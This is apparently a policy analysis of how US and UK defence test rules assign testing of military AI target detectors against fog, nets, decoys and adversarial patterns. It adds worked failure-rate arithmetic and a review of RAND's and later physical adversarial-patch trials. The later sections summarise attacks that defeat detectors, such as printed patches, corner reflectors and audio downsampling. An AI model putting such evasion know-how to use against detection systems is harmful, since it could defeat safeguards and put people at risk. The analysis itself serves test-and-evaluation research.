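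A test director could reasonably assign nets to either team, and each team could reasonably believe that nets were the other's responsibility. Each programme's integrated test team, a planning group that must define the requirements and resources for both kinds of testing, is best placed to settle this. Manual 5000.101 gives the group the authority to assign nets but does not require it to do so.

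The manual avoids this problem in one place. Test plans must account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits, and the examples include "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning", so testers have to consider corrupted data whether or not an enemy corrupted it. A similar phrase about accidental or deliberate concealment would have covered both a truck under a tree and a truck under a net.

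The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because test procedures are most mature there. The truck detector learned this way, so the manual covers it. The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. If a drone used a generative model to describe a scene to its operator, the manual's rules would not apply to that model, although the same paint might confuse it.

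### The general rules for testing weapons

The AI manual supplements the Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which applies to military systems of all kinds. The instruction requires operational tests to cover "the full spectrum of natural and man-made environments", including relevant extremes. Tests must also cover the threats and targets the military expects during the system's life.

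The requirement that targets be representative offers a simple way to assign camouflage. If enemy trucks usually carry nets, a test that uses only bare trucks does not meet the requirement. On this reading, operational testers have to include nets whether or not anybody considers a net an attack on the model. The reading is persuasive for equipment that the enemy already uses, but less so for stripes that nobody expects.

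The instruction provides for follow-on tests to cover changes after a system enters service. The listed reasons for holding one include new threats and targets, so a new enemy vehicle clearly qualifies. Testers must also plan these tests more flexibly when an AI system changes over time or enemy tactics change quickly.

Live fire testers also follow the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), manual 5000.99. For offensive systems, planners must evaluate the effect of "adversary countermeasures, defenses, TTP" (tactics, techniques and procedures). Nets and decoys are countermeasures in the ordinary sense, and waiting for fog is a tactic. The clearest instruction to test conditions chosen by the enemy is therefore in a manual about weapons in general, which assigns that testing to the live fire side.

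Because the clause concerns a weapon's lethal effects, a narrow reader could apply it only to what happens once the weapon reaches a truck, when a net makes little difference. But the manual also calls for end-to-end tests against representative targets, and it is hard to test an attack drone that way without making it find a target. A reconnaissance drone that only reports what it sees, however, may not count as an offensive system.

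The manual's references to decoys are not much help, because its lists of things to test for survivability include them among the American system's own defences, alongside flares and "honeypots", which are fake computer systems that attract hackers.

Two other provisions are more useful to an approver. One requires operational testers to represent, where applicable, the enemy's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action". The distinction between likely and dangerous resembles the one between the natural and adversarial claims, except that an enemy chooses both courses. An assault in fog could be the most likely course, the most dangerous or both. However, the provision's examples are mostly cyberattacks, jamming, physical weapons, and chemical or nuclear effects, so a planner working down the list would not be reminded of camouflage.

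The other provision concerns the risk assessment that determines the scope of testing. Planners must consider terrain, climate, vegetation and opposing forces together. Where they lack details about a specific threat, Manual 5000.99 advises them to consider "categories or families of threats". Before May 2026, a planner could have used this advice to justify testing unusual paint schemes as a family, even without any report of zebra stripes. The advice is probably the best basis in these rules for testing a countermeasure before the enemy uses it, but it isn't binding, and a planner would still have to think of treating paint as a family.

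### Autonomous weapons and adaptive enemies

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) addresses the enemy more directly. It requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work in realistic environments against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive does not require that a countermeasure be computed or aimed at the software, so white paint applied with a brush could qualify.

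The directive's glossary lists decoys and "other enemy countermeasures or actions" among the causes of failure, along with coding errors and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. It does not separate natural failures from adversarial ones. An approver using this list would have reason to ask about every condition discussed so far, including the new vehicle.

The directive covers weapons but not unarmed platforms, so the same detector could be subject to it on an attack drone and exempt on an unarmed surveillance drone. An attack drone is still covered when an operator makes the final choice of target, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that finds potential targets and presents them to an operator. Such a weapon must meet the testing requirements, but it normally does not need the additional review by senior officials that many autonomous weapons require.

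The directive is also mainly about weapons that attack the wrong target. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while meeting the mission's objectives. A strike on a civilian lorry under a farmer's netting would be an unintended engagement. A drone that overlooks a striped truck fails to perform as intended but engages nothing. The phrase about mission objectives still gives testers a reason to measure such misses.

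Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if the countermeasures expected against it differ substantially from those expected against the version approved earlier. The rule does not clearly apply if the enemy repaints its trucks while the weapon stays the same. A separate duty to monitor the operational environment for changes that call for more testing partly covers such cases.

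The military departments and agencies must carry out realistic tests, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing evaluates whether the systems under his oversight have met the standard. The directive doesn't divide countermeasures between operational and live fire testers; that division is in the AI manual and depends on the meaning of "evasion".

### Countermeasures from an intelligence list

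An older rule relied instead on intelligence agencies to list the countermeasures. The Defense Acquisition University's *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*, a reference page for programme staff, quotes it from the *Defense Acquisition Guidebook*. Under the rule, a programme's test master plan should describe how testers will demonstrate performance against threats "and their countermeasures", as identified in a threat document validated by the Defense Intelligence Agency or another military intelligence organisation.

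This has three advantages. One plan covers developmental, operational and live fire testing, so a countermeasure on the list is harder for everyone to overlook. Validation stops developers from choosing an easy enemy and testers from inventing an implausible one. Finally, nobody has to decide whether a net is natural or adversarial, since they only have to check whether the document lists it.

But the tests can be only as complete as the list. A document validated in April 2026, before the first reports of zebra stripes, would probably not have included them. A tester could have shown good performance against every listed countermeasure and complied fully with the rule without learning anything about stripes. A smaller weakness is that the rule refers to a threat's countermeasures, and it is unclear whether these include the paint on an unarmed supply truck, which is more a target than a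 threat. Instruction 5000.98 avoids that doubt by referring to "threats and targets" throughout.

### Which rules stood in late 2026

Newer documents govern most of what the old rule covered. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) now covers master plans and cancelled a 2017 guidebook on them. Instruction 5000.98 requires testers to use the intelligence agencies' latest knowledge, and programme managers to focus on emerging and projected threats. These duties are broader than demonstrating performance against a list. An approver can still use the old wording as a checklist, but should cite the 2024 documents as the source of the obligation.

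Instruction 5000.98 also replaced the operational and live fire parts of an earlier instruction, 5000.89. The rest of 5000.89 remained in use, and in February 2026 the department, by then calling itself the Department of War, relied on it to issue *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026). The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records no change to 5000.98 between December 2024 and April 2026. *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page from the test director's office (DOT&E), lists the AI manual as one of five that accompany the instruction. However, the instruction refers testers of AI systems to manual 5000.97, whereas the AI manual is numbered 5000.101.

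Directive 3000.09 is the least settled of these documents. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, with no reliable public report of a new version by early December. The 2023 wording is therefore the best available guide, but an approver should check for a replacement before relying on it. If there is one, the approver should check that it keeps the phrase about adaptive adversaries, which is the directive's strongest reason to test nets and paint.

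The Pentagon also published guidebooks in 2025 on the developmental testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change a design cheaply, so it is a good time to find out whether a detector depends on green paint. The guidebooks are advisory, so they can help a programme choose its tests but cannot by themselves require either team to test a decoy.

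More changes are likely. In January 2026 a new process replaced the armed forces' previous one for setting equipment requirements. A requirement that mentions nets would give testers a much firmer basis than any general rule. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has recommended revising the test policies to involve testers earlier, use more iterative methods and seek continuing input from users. The department agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. Those changes could help testers react sooner to a new countermeasure, but they do not determine who is responsible for it.

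### British policy and the American toolkits

Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It implements the ministry's five ethical principles for AI, one of which requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Camouflage could be a matter of robustness, because the detector has to cope with an unfamiliar appearance, or of security, because an enemy is trying to defeat it. Since the principle covers both, a British approver has good grounds to ask for a camouflage test, but the principle does not determine which specialists should run it.

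The Pentagon's software for testing image models has a similar division. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has sponsored two open-source toolkits. One, the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) from the company Kitware, alters existing images to imitate changes in the camera or the surroundings, such as blur, haze, different lighting and sensor noise. A tester can increase the haze step by step and record where the detector begins to fail.

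The other toolkit is IBM's Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART). The tester supplies a model and images, and HEART computes adversarial examples against them, including small pixel changes and printable patches.

Blurring a photograph or optimising a patch does not show how a detector responds to a standard net over a truck. NRTK's haze does not hide the wheels while leaving the cab visible, and nothing in HEART's search steers it towards the pattern a soldier would paint with a brush. Decoys are even further from either method, since an inflatable tank is a separate object. Running both toolkits would therefore give an approver one set of results labelled "natural" and another labelled "adversarial", even if neither included a picture of a net. To test these cases, a tester could photograph real nets and decoys or add them with an image-generating model, as Stein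 and colleagues did for camouflage.

### What each text covers

In the table below, "explicit" means the condition, or a category that clearly includes it, appears in the text, as "countermeasures" includes nets. "Arguable" means a tester could read the condition into the text but a colleague could reasonably disagree. "Silent" means the text gives no real basis for requiring a test. The entries for Manual 5000.99 assume that the detector is part of a weapon and that finding the target counts towards its lethal effect. The entries for the threat-document rule assume that the intelligence document lists the condition.

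| Text | Chance weather | Weather the enemy waits for | Nets and paint | Decoys | New enemy vehicle | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101, independent test data | Explicit | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Manual 5000.101, live fire tests | Silent | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Silent | Explicit |
| Instruction 5000.98, operational tests | Explicit | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Explicit | Arguable |
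| Manual 5000.99, weapons in general | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Directive 3000.09, autonomy in weapons | Explicit | Arguable | Explicit | Explicit | Arguable | Explicit |
| Threat-document rule | Silent | Arguable | Explicit | Explicit | Arguable | Explicit |

The "arguable" entries for weather the enemy waits for leave out a further problem. Testers can easily include foggy images under the rules for independent test data or operational tests, but neither text includes an instruction to consider how much more often fog will be present when the enemy chooses the day.

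## Estimating failure when the enemy picks the weather

Weather is the simplest enemy-chosen condition to analyse because the enemy doesn't make it and controls only how much of its activity takes place in each kind of weather. Testers can therefore measure a detector's performance in fog directly, without imagining a new kind of paint or decoy. But they can't measure in advance how often the detector will have to work in fog.

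### Fog around Pokrovsk

The best-known recent example is the Russian advance into Pokrovsk, an eastern Ukrainian city that had about 60,000 people before the war. Russian forces reached its outskirts in late 2024, but Ukrainian drones, mines and artillery kept their vehicles out. On 6 November 2025 a truck drove in under cover of fog, the first Russian vehicle to do so, according to Euromaidan Press' *First Russian truck enters Pokrovsk as fog blinds Ukrainian drones* (2025). Five days later Ukraine's 7th Corps reported that Russia was using the low visibility, which hampered drone surveillance and strikes, to push more troops into the city. Ukraine put their number at 300, according to Kyiv Independent's *Under heavy fog, Russia presses into Pokrovsk* (2025).

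Russian troops did much the same near Hulyaipole, on another part of the front. Ukrainian military sources there described small groups advancing on foot or on motorcycles in weather that kept Ukrainian drones from flying, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 11, 2025*.

A Ukrainian officer estimated that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could slip into Pokrovsk in rain or fog, compared with no more than 10 in fair weather, when drones could fly freely (Institute for the Study of War, *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk*, 2025). This is only one person's estimate, and it doesn't separate rain from fog, but it gives an approver a needed and rarely available comparison of enemy activity in good and bad weather.

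The institute gave more weight to months of Russian drone strikes on Ukrainian supply routes than to the weather, which it did not think decided the battle. The offensive had lasted 21 months and involved at least 170,000 Russian troops. Ukraine was also unusually vulnerable to fog because, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine dominates with drones—until fog arrives in Pokrovsk* (2025) points out, its forces use drones to make up for a shortage of infantry, who can still fight when visibility is poor. Bad weather did not stop the drones completely. In late November the 7th Corps was still flying reconnaissance and carrying out strikes, though it said small-arms fire accounted for most of the Russians it killed or wounded in Pokrovsk on the 27th and 28th, according to RBC-Ukraine (2025).

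These reports are about drones and their pilots, and none of them measures how well recognition software performed. If an approval rests on a claim about the whole system, that claim has to count a drone that cannot take off as a failure, even if the detector on board is excellent, because the drone misses every truck. Recorded drone video also comes from days when drones could fly, so a test set assembled from it will probably contain very little dense fog.

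The reports also leave it unclear whether Russian commanders waited for fog or pushed harder once it arrived. This makes no difference to estimating failures, because in both cases more of the activity took place in fog than the weather records alone would predict.

### Snow and Project Maven

Armed forces publish few measurements of how well their software recognises objects in bad weather. The most discussed evidence comes from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to find objects in drone video and later added satellite images. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, says Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The training data came largely from deserts, and the success rate was lower elsewhere.

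The corps discovered the problem with snow in February 2022, when it began using Maven to help Ukraine find Russian forces. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on the programme, said in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the software "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". The software began to find things after the team collected more satellite images, had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, and trained them on the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv.

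A review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy*, also mentions the trouble with snow, along with trouble recognising tanks whose turrets had been blown off. It reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. This suggests that a change of background alone can lower a detector's success rate by 40 percentage points, though it would be wrong to apply that figure to snow.

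Later accounts describe a recovery but don't quantify it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that by May 2022 the corps had resolved its early technical difficulties and was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, with a record of 267 in one day. That count doesn't include the tanks that the software missed, so it can't be turned into a failure rate, and the snow had also melted by May.

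Maven's performance in snow may be a poor guide to its performance in fog. Snow changes the appearance of a scene but usually leaves a tank visible, so new training images can fix much of the problem. Dense fog removes the contrast between the tank and its surroundings, and training cannot restore detail that never reached the camera. A different sensor might still detect the tank, and Maven uses radar and infrared as well as ordinary images, partly to see through cloud. An approver therefore needs a failure rate in fog for the particular combination of sensor and software.

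*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a US National Academies report for the Air Force, comes close to treating fog as something an enemy could exploit. It defines "AI corruption" as covering both deliberate and unintentional causes. Its examples of accidental or environmental causes include heavy rain and fog, while its deliberate examples are attacks such as destroying a sensor. An enemy who waits for rain belongs partly in each group. The chapter also warns that a model with no training data from freezing weather will be inaccurate in it, which is similar to what happened to Maven.

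### Frequency times failure rate

A simple formula shows how much the enemy's choice matters. Let *w* be the share of encounters that take place in a given kind of weather, and *f* the detector's failure rate in that weather. The overall failure rate *F* is the sum of the products:

*F* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Suppose a detector meets three kinds of weather (all the figures are invented).

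| Weather | Share of time | Failure rate | Failures per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 1% | 80 |
| Haze | 17% | 4% | 68 |
| Dense fog | 3% | 30% | 90 |
| All weather | 100% | 2.38% | 238 |

If the enemy ignores the weather, the detector fails 2.38% of the time. Dense fog already causes more failures than clear weather does, despite being rare.

Now suppose the enemy shifts its movements so that half of them take place in dense fog, with the rest split between clear weather and haze in the usual proportion. Outside fog, the detector fails (0.80 × 1% + 0.17 × 4%) / 0.97, or about 1.5% of the time. The overall rate is therefore

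0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 1.5% ≈ 15.8%.

If all the movements take place in fog, the rate is 30%. The detector and the climate are the same in each case.

The officer's figures from Pokrovsk give some idea of how realistic a shift to one half would be. The middle of his range is about 3.5 soldiers getting in during bad weather for every one in fair weather. If bad weather occurred 3% of the time, an enemy with that habit would carry out about 10% of its activity in it, and the detector in the example would fail 4.3% of the time. In a wet autumn with bad weather a fifth of the time, the share would be 47% and the failure rate nearly 15%. The season alone would account for about 7 percentage points of that failure rate, or roughly half, because fog would be more common whatever the enemy did. The calculation is rough because it applies the detector's fog figure to rain as well and treats the officer's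 upper limits as averages, but it suggests that one half is not far-fetched.

The formula also assumes that the failure rate within each category stays the same when the enemy chooses the moment. An enemy can exploit this assumption because a category such as "dense fog" covers a range of conditions. If two-thirds of the foggy hours are moderately bad, with a failure rate of 15%, and one-third are very bad, with a rate of 60%, the average is 30%. An enemy that waits for the very bad hours raises the rate to 60%. Testers can limit the problem by dividing fog into narrower bands of visibility.

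The enemy may also send out different forces in fog than in clear weather. Around Pokrovsk and Hulyaipole it sent small groups on foot and on motorcycles. A failure rate measured on parked lorries would be a poor estimate of the rate for motorcycles in the same fog, so the trials should include whatever the enemy is likely to send out in fog.

### Too few foggy trials

A random test can estimate the natural failure rate well but the failure rate in fog poorly. Out of 1,000 trials at natural frequencies, about 30 will be in dense fog. Suppose the detector fails 9 of them. The best estimate of the failure rate in fog is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from roughly 15% to 49%. If half the enemy's activity were in fog, the overall failure rate could be from about 8% to 25%, even with the other two rates known exactly. If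 the detector had passed all 30 trials, the upper limit on its failure rate in fog, by the rule of three, would still be about 10%.

The estimate from the whole test looks much more precise than the one for fog. With 24 failures in 1,000 trials, the interval for the natural rate runs from about 1.5% to 3.6%. An approver who sees only that interval cannot tell that the fog estimate is based on 30 trials.

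To estimate a failure rate near 30% to within 5 percentage points either way, the standard formula gives

*n* = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 320

trials in fog. The factor of 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. A random test would need about 10,700 trials in total to include that many.

A better approach is to fix the number of trials for each kind of weather in advance. Suppose testers divide the same 1,000 trials into 320 in fog, 340 in haze and 340 in clear weather. They can then estimate the fog rate to within 5 points instead of about 17. To recover the natural rate, they multiply each result by the share of time that weather occurs and add the products. In this example, that estimate is accurate to within about 0.9 points, the same as in the random test. The additional fog trials don't make it less precise, because the random test ran too few trials in fog and haze, and clear weather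 contributes little uncertainty per trial.

The multiplication is essential. Without it, the testers would report a rate of about 11%, which reflects only the proportions they happened to choose.

Finding enough fog for testing is difficult in practice. Frames from a single misty morning are not independent trials, so testers need many such mornings. Like the enemy, they may have to wait for fog or travel to a place where it is common. Artificial haze from the Natural Robustness Toolkit can supplement the real trials, but testers still have to compare it with real fog.

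### The worst average over a permitted set

Testing in each kind of weather gives a failure rate for each but doesn't determine how to combine them. Weighting the rates by how often each kind of weather occurs underestimates failure if the enemy can wait for bad weather. Assuming that the enemy always moves in the worst weather is safe but often unrealistic, because an army that moved only in dense fog would run out of food.

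Distributionally robust estimation offers a way between these extremes. The approver specifies a set *W* of frequencies that the enemy could plausibly bring about, and calculates the worst average within it:

*F*(*W*) = max (*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ), taken over every *w* in *W*.

If *W* contains only the natural frequencies, the estimated failure rate is the natural rate, 2.38%. If *W* contains every possible combination, the estimate is the failure rate in the worst weather, 30%. Any other *W* gives an estimate between the two.

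When the limits are simple caps on each kind of weather, no special software is necessary. The approver fills the worst weather up to its cap, then the next worst, and continues until the shares add up to 100%. With a cap of 50% on fog and none on haze, the worst case is half fog and half haze:

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 4% = 17%.

This is slightly higher than the earlier 15.8%, because here the enemy also avoids clear weather during the other half of its activity.

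Choosing the caps is the hard part, and a reasonable starting point is how long the enemy can wait. Suppose that each day independently has a 3% chance of fog, and that a unit will move on the first foggy day within its deadline, or on the last day if no fog comes. The chance of fog within *d* days is 1 − 0.97ᵈ.

| Time the enemy can wait | Share of moves in fog | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
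| One day | 3% | 2.4% |
| One week | 19% | 7.0% |
| 30 days | 60% | 18.6% |
| 90 days | 94% | 28.2% |

The table divides the moves outside fog between clear weather and haze in the natural proportion. It also shows that using one cap for all enemy activity would be a mistake, because a truck carrying food to the front can't wait a month, while a planned assault often can. An approver should estimate the two separately, particularly if missing an assault would do far more harm than missing a supply run.

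If fog usually lasts six hours, fog in 3% of hours is enough for fog on about 12% of days, and a unit that can wait a week then has a 59% chance of getting some. Fog also comes in spells and seasons, which this calculation ignores. A better method is to go through several years of local weather records, treat each day as a possible starting date, and count how often usable fog arrived before the deadline. The approver should do this by month, since November, for example, could be much foggier than the annual average.

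Other facts can lower the cap. A road can carry only so many vehicles during one foggy morning, and drivers have to see where they are going. In the institute's account of Pokrovsk, muddy roads trapped Ukrainian vehicles, and bad weather can slow an attacker in the same way. Observed behaviour is a useful check on the result. If a calculation for a foggy autumn put nearly all Russian movement in fog, the officer's ratio of three or four to one would suggest the cap was too high, at least for infiltration on foot.

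The estimate is only as accurate as the failure rates used in it. Because there were only 30 fog trials, the approver should also repeat the calculation with the upper end of the interval, 49%, which raises the worst case for a 50% cap from 17% to about 27%. A few hundred more trials in fog would do more to settle the decision than weeks of arguing about the cap.

### The same dispute over terrorism

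Specialists in terrorism risk had already argued over whether to assign probabilities to an intelligent opponent's choices. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism using probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers had developed for accidents at nuclear reactors. The analyst estimates the probability of each event in a chain and multiplies them to find the risk.

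The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found that the department's assessment contained mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. It also questioned how the assessment modelled terrorists' behaviour, and set out alternatives. The department objected that the President had prescribed the scope of its assessments, and that the council's committee had strayed from its job of reviewing the method. The department enclosed with its reply a poll of risk experts and a review of earlier attempts to apply probability to an "intelligent adversary".

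The central disagreement became clearer in 2010, when Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended using probabilities to estimate terrorism risk. They wrote that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that terrorism does not differ fundamentally from a natural hazard in this respect. They defined risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times the harm it would do.

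Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists act on what they themselves know. In one of their examples, an attacker can see the defender's ranking of five possible attacks and always picks the third. The top-ranked attacks then never happen, so publishing the ranking has made it wrong. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, any ranking comes true, even a random one.

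Another of their examples fits weather almost exactly. An attacker checks the odds each day and attacks only if the chance of success is at least *p*. The probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs, depends on how patient the attacker is. In the three-weather example, an enemy that insists on at least a 3% chance of slipping past the detector will move in haze or fog. It waits five days on average, and the detector fails on 7.9% of its moves. An enemy that insists on at least 20% moves only in fog, waits about 33 days on average, and gets past 30% of the time. An analyst who doesn't know *p* cannot work out the failure rate, even with careful measurements of the detector.

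Brown and Cox also showed how an attacker's private research can change the best defence. In their example, the attacker chooses between plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either. A defender relying on conventional analysis would expect plan B and defend only against that. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 576,000.

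The defender usually doesn't know what the attacker can find out. Brown and Cox recommend listing the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender does know, called an uncertainty set, and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. If the attacker can research both plans, defending only against B leads to an expected 342,000 deaths, while the split defence never leads to more than 144,000 in any case they consider. If the attacker can learn nothing useful, the split defence is worse, with 120,000 expected deaths instead of 60,000. Caps on fog involve the same trade-off, because a detector improved for fog may be worse value if the enemy never waits for fog.

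Ezell answered in a letter, which Brown and Cox quote in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011). He said that they had repackaged limitations his own group had already identified, that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown the methods would scale beyond "simple toy examples". He also objected to their remark, based on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, that expert forecasts of such events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

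They are right that a counterexample refutes the claim that terrorism is no different from a natural hazard. But it does not show how large the error usually is, and Ezell's question about scale was fair to ask of anyone proposing a replacement. Their assurance that "better risk analysis is easy" is also hard to accept, because deciding which probabilities belong in the uncertainty set takes the same sort of expert judgement they distrust.

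Weather is a much easier case than terrorism. Testers can list the conditions and measure the failure rate in each, so they need judgement only to set limits on how often the enemy acts in each. Those limits have a physical basis in weather records, food supplies and deadlines. As with the striped trucks, an approver can also work backwards from the highest acceptable failure rate. If that is 5%, fog can account for at most about 12% of the activity in the example. In the table of waiting times, fog's share exceeds that limit when the enemy can wait a week, which would be enough to refuse approval for use against assaults in such a climate.

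Whether developers plan for chance or for a strategic opponent also affects where they should focus their effort. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compared ways of dividing a limited budget among sites needing protection. The best policy against chance was to concentrate the money on the sites where it would have the greatest effect, while the best policy against a strategic opponent was to spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. The common practice of dividing the budget proportionally was not optimal in either case.

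A similar reversal occurs with the detector. Suppose the developers can either halve the failure rate in clear weather, from 1% to 0.5%, or cut the rate in fog from 30% to 20%, but not both. At the natural frequencies, the work on clear weather helps more, because it lowers the overall failure rate by 0.4 percentage points and the work on fog lowers it by 0.3. If half the enemy's activity takes place in fog, the work on clear weather lowers the overall rate by only 0.2 points, while the work on fog lowers it by 5.

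## Testing against camouflage and decoys

Testers can wait for fog, but they can't film camouflage or decoys until someone hangs a net, paints a truck or inflates a tank. They therefore have to choose which countermeasures to build, and a poor choice can make a detector look much better or worse than it is. Published experiments only partly guide that choice, because most researchers have tested computed patterns and few have tested the nets and branches that armies use every day.

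### RAND's experiments of 2022

Zhang and colleagues, whose RAND report classed ordinary nets and paint as "nonadversarial", also tried computed patterns on a real vehicle. They designed the patterns with full knowledge of three detectors and fixed printed versions to a Jeep or laid them on the ground along its route. They drove the Jeep around a remote desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet.

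When the researchers pasted the patterns into images by computer, detection fell to nearly zero on all three detectors. The printed patterns had much less effect. At about 100 feet, a pattern could make a detector report the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that height, the pattern stopped working because the camera could no longer capture it clearly.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe what appears to be the same trial and report an even more negative result. They found no frame in which a printed pattern worked as intended. The two accounts may differ only over whether splitting the Jeep into two boxes counts as an effect.

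The trial in the second paper is good evidence that these patterns failed, but weak evidence about a pattern designed for the height at which a particular drone flies. The researchers had optimised some of the patterns on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground. At that scale the smaller pattern would be 48 metres wide, but they printed it on paper four feet wide, about 40 times smaller. In digital tests, resizing a pattern by about a tenth could remove its effect completely. Only one of the patterns had been trained with random changes of size, and it still failed.

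Hartnett and colleagues' digital results also show that "nearly zero" can describe two very different failures. One detector had learned from drone photographs of a Humvee. The larger pattern cut its mean average precision from 71 to 2, but its average recall, which reflects the share of real vehicles found, fell only from 77 to 73. The detector still found most of the Humvees and also drew a crowd of false boxes on the pattern. Another detector, trained on overhead pictures of cars, went from 45 to 0 in precision and from 62 to 1 in recall, so it really had stopped finding the cars. An operator would see a screen full of false alarms in the first case and an almost empty one in the second. (The recall score allows up to 100 boxes per image, so at a normal threshold the first detector might have missed more Humvees than the score suggests.)

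Zhang and colleagues also tested detection in synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes collected along an aircraft's path and works at night. A corner reflector, a three-sided metal shape that sends back a strong echo, is a cheap way to interfere with it. The researchers simulated the echo of a one-foot reflector and added it to the centre of each vehicle in a set of radar images. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene left the score at 57. After they retrained the detector to cope with a central reflector, it scored 56.

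That recovery applies to the same reflector in the same position. The researchers expected a large enough reflector could hide a vehicle completely, but they did not test one. They also did not put any real reflectors in front of a radar.

Their work on voice recordings supports including crude countermeasures in any trial. A computed attack lowered a speaker-recognition system's accuracy from 82% to 70%. Lowering the recording's sampling rate, which requires no knowledge of the system, reduced it to 32%.

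The report acknowledges that it tested only a few combinations of model and attack, and that it considered only attempts to hide, leaving deception by decoys for later work. One of its reassurances also needs more caution. It calculates that even a pattern that worked 99% of the time would let the software identify a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds of video, but this treats each frame as an independent chance. The distance, angle and light hardly change from one frame to the next, so a pattern that hides a truck in one frame will probably hide it in the following hundred.

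### Trials since 2024

The best recent evidence on ordinary camouflage comes from Stein and colleagues, a Dutch team. They trained a detector on bare vehicles and tested it on camouflaged ones. Its mean average precision was 86.6 on bare vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. It scored 54.1 with foliage, 60.4 with nets and 75.4 with multi-spectral camouflage. The last figure comes from only four types of vehicle, compared with seven for the others, so it does not prove that multi-spectral camouflage is the least effective.

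Much of this drop may come from misidentified vehicles rather than missed ones. In most of these close-ups the vehicle remained clearly visible, and the researchers say the main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart. Calling a camouflaged Leopard 2 an M1A2 lowers a detector's score, but the mistake matters little to an operator who only needs to know that a tank is there. The same net might cause real misses when viewed from a drone, but that can't be judged from these photographs.

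The team also tried a deliberately crude form of training, drawing black bars across pictures of bare vehicles. This raised the score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 62.6. Realistic artificial camouflage raised it to 69.9, still well short of the score on bare vehicles. Neither method noticeably harmed performance on bare vehicles, so developers have little reason to leave such training out. But the best general method lowered the score on multi-spectral camouflage from 75.4 to 70.9, a loss that an average over all camouflage would have hidden.

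Printed patterns worked better in a later report than on RAND's Jeep. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports results for real cars filmed from a building about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres, both higher than the 100 feet (30 metres) at which RAND's patterns stopped working. In the street scene, a print of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof cut the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, even for moving cars. Results in the car park varied far more, and included 21% of normal confidence in shade and 75% in sunshine.

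The pattern's designers allowed for changes in size and angle when they calculated it, which may explain part of the difference from RAND. They also had full knowledge of the detector, an older model called YOLOv3. The table of physical results cites an earlier work, so the filming may predate 2026.

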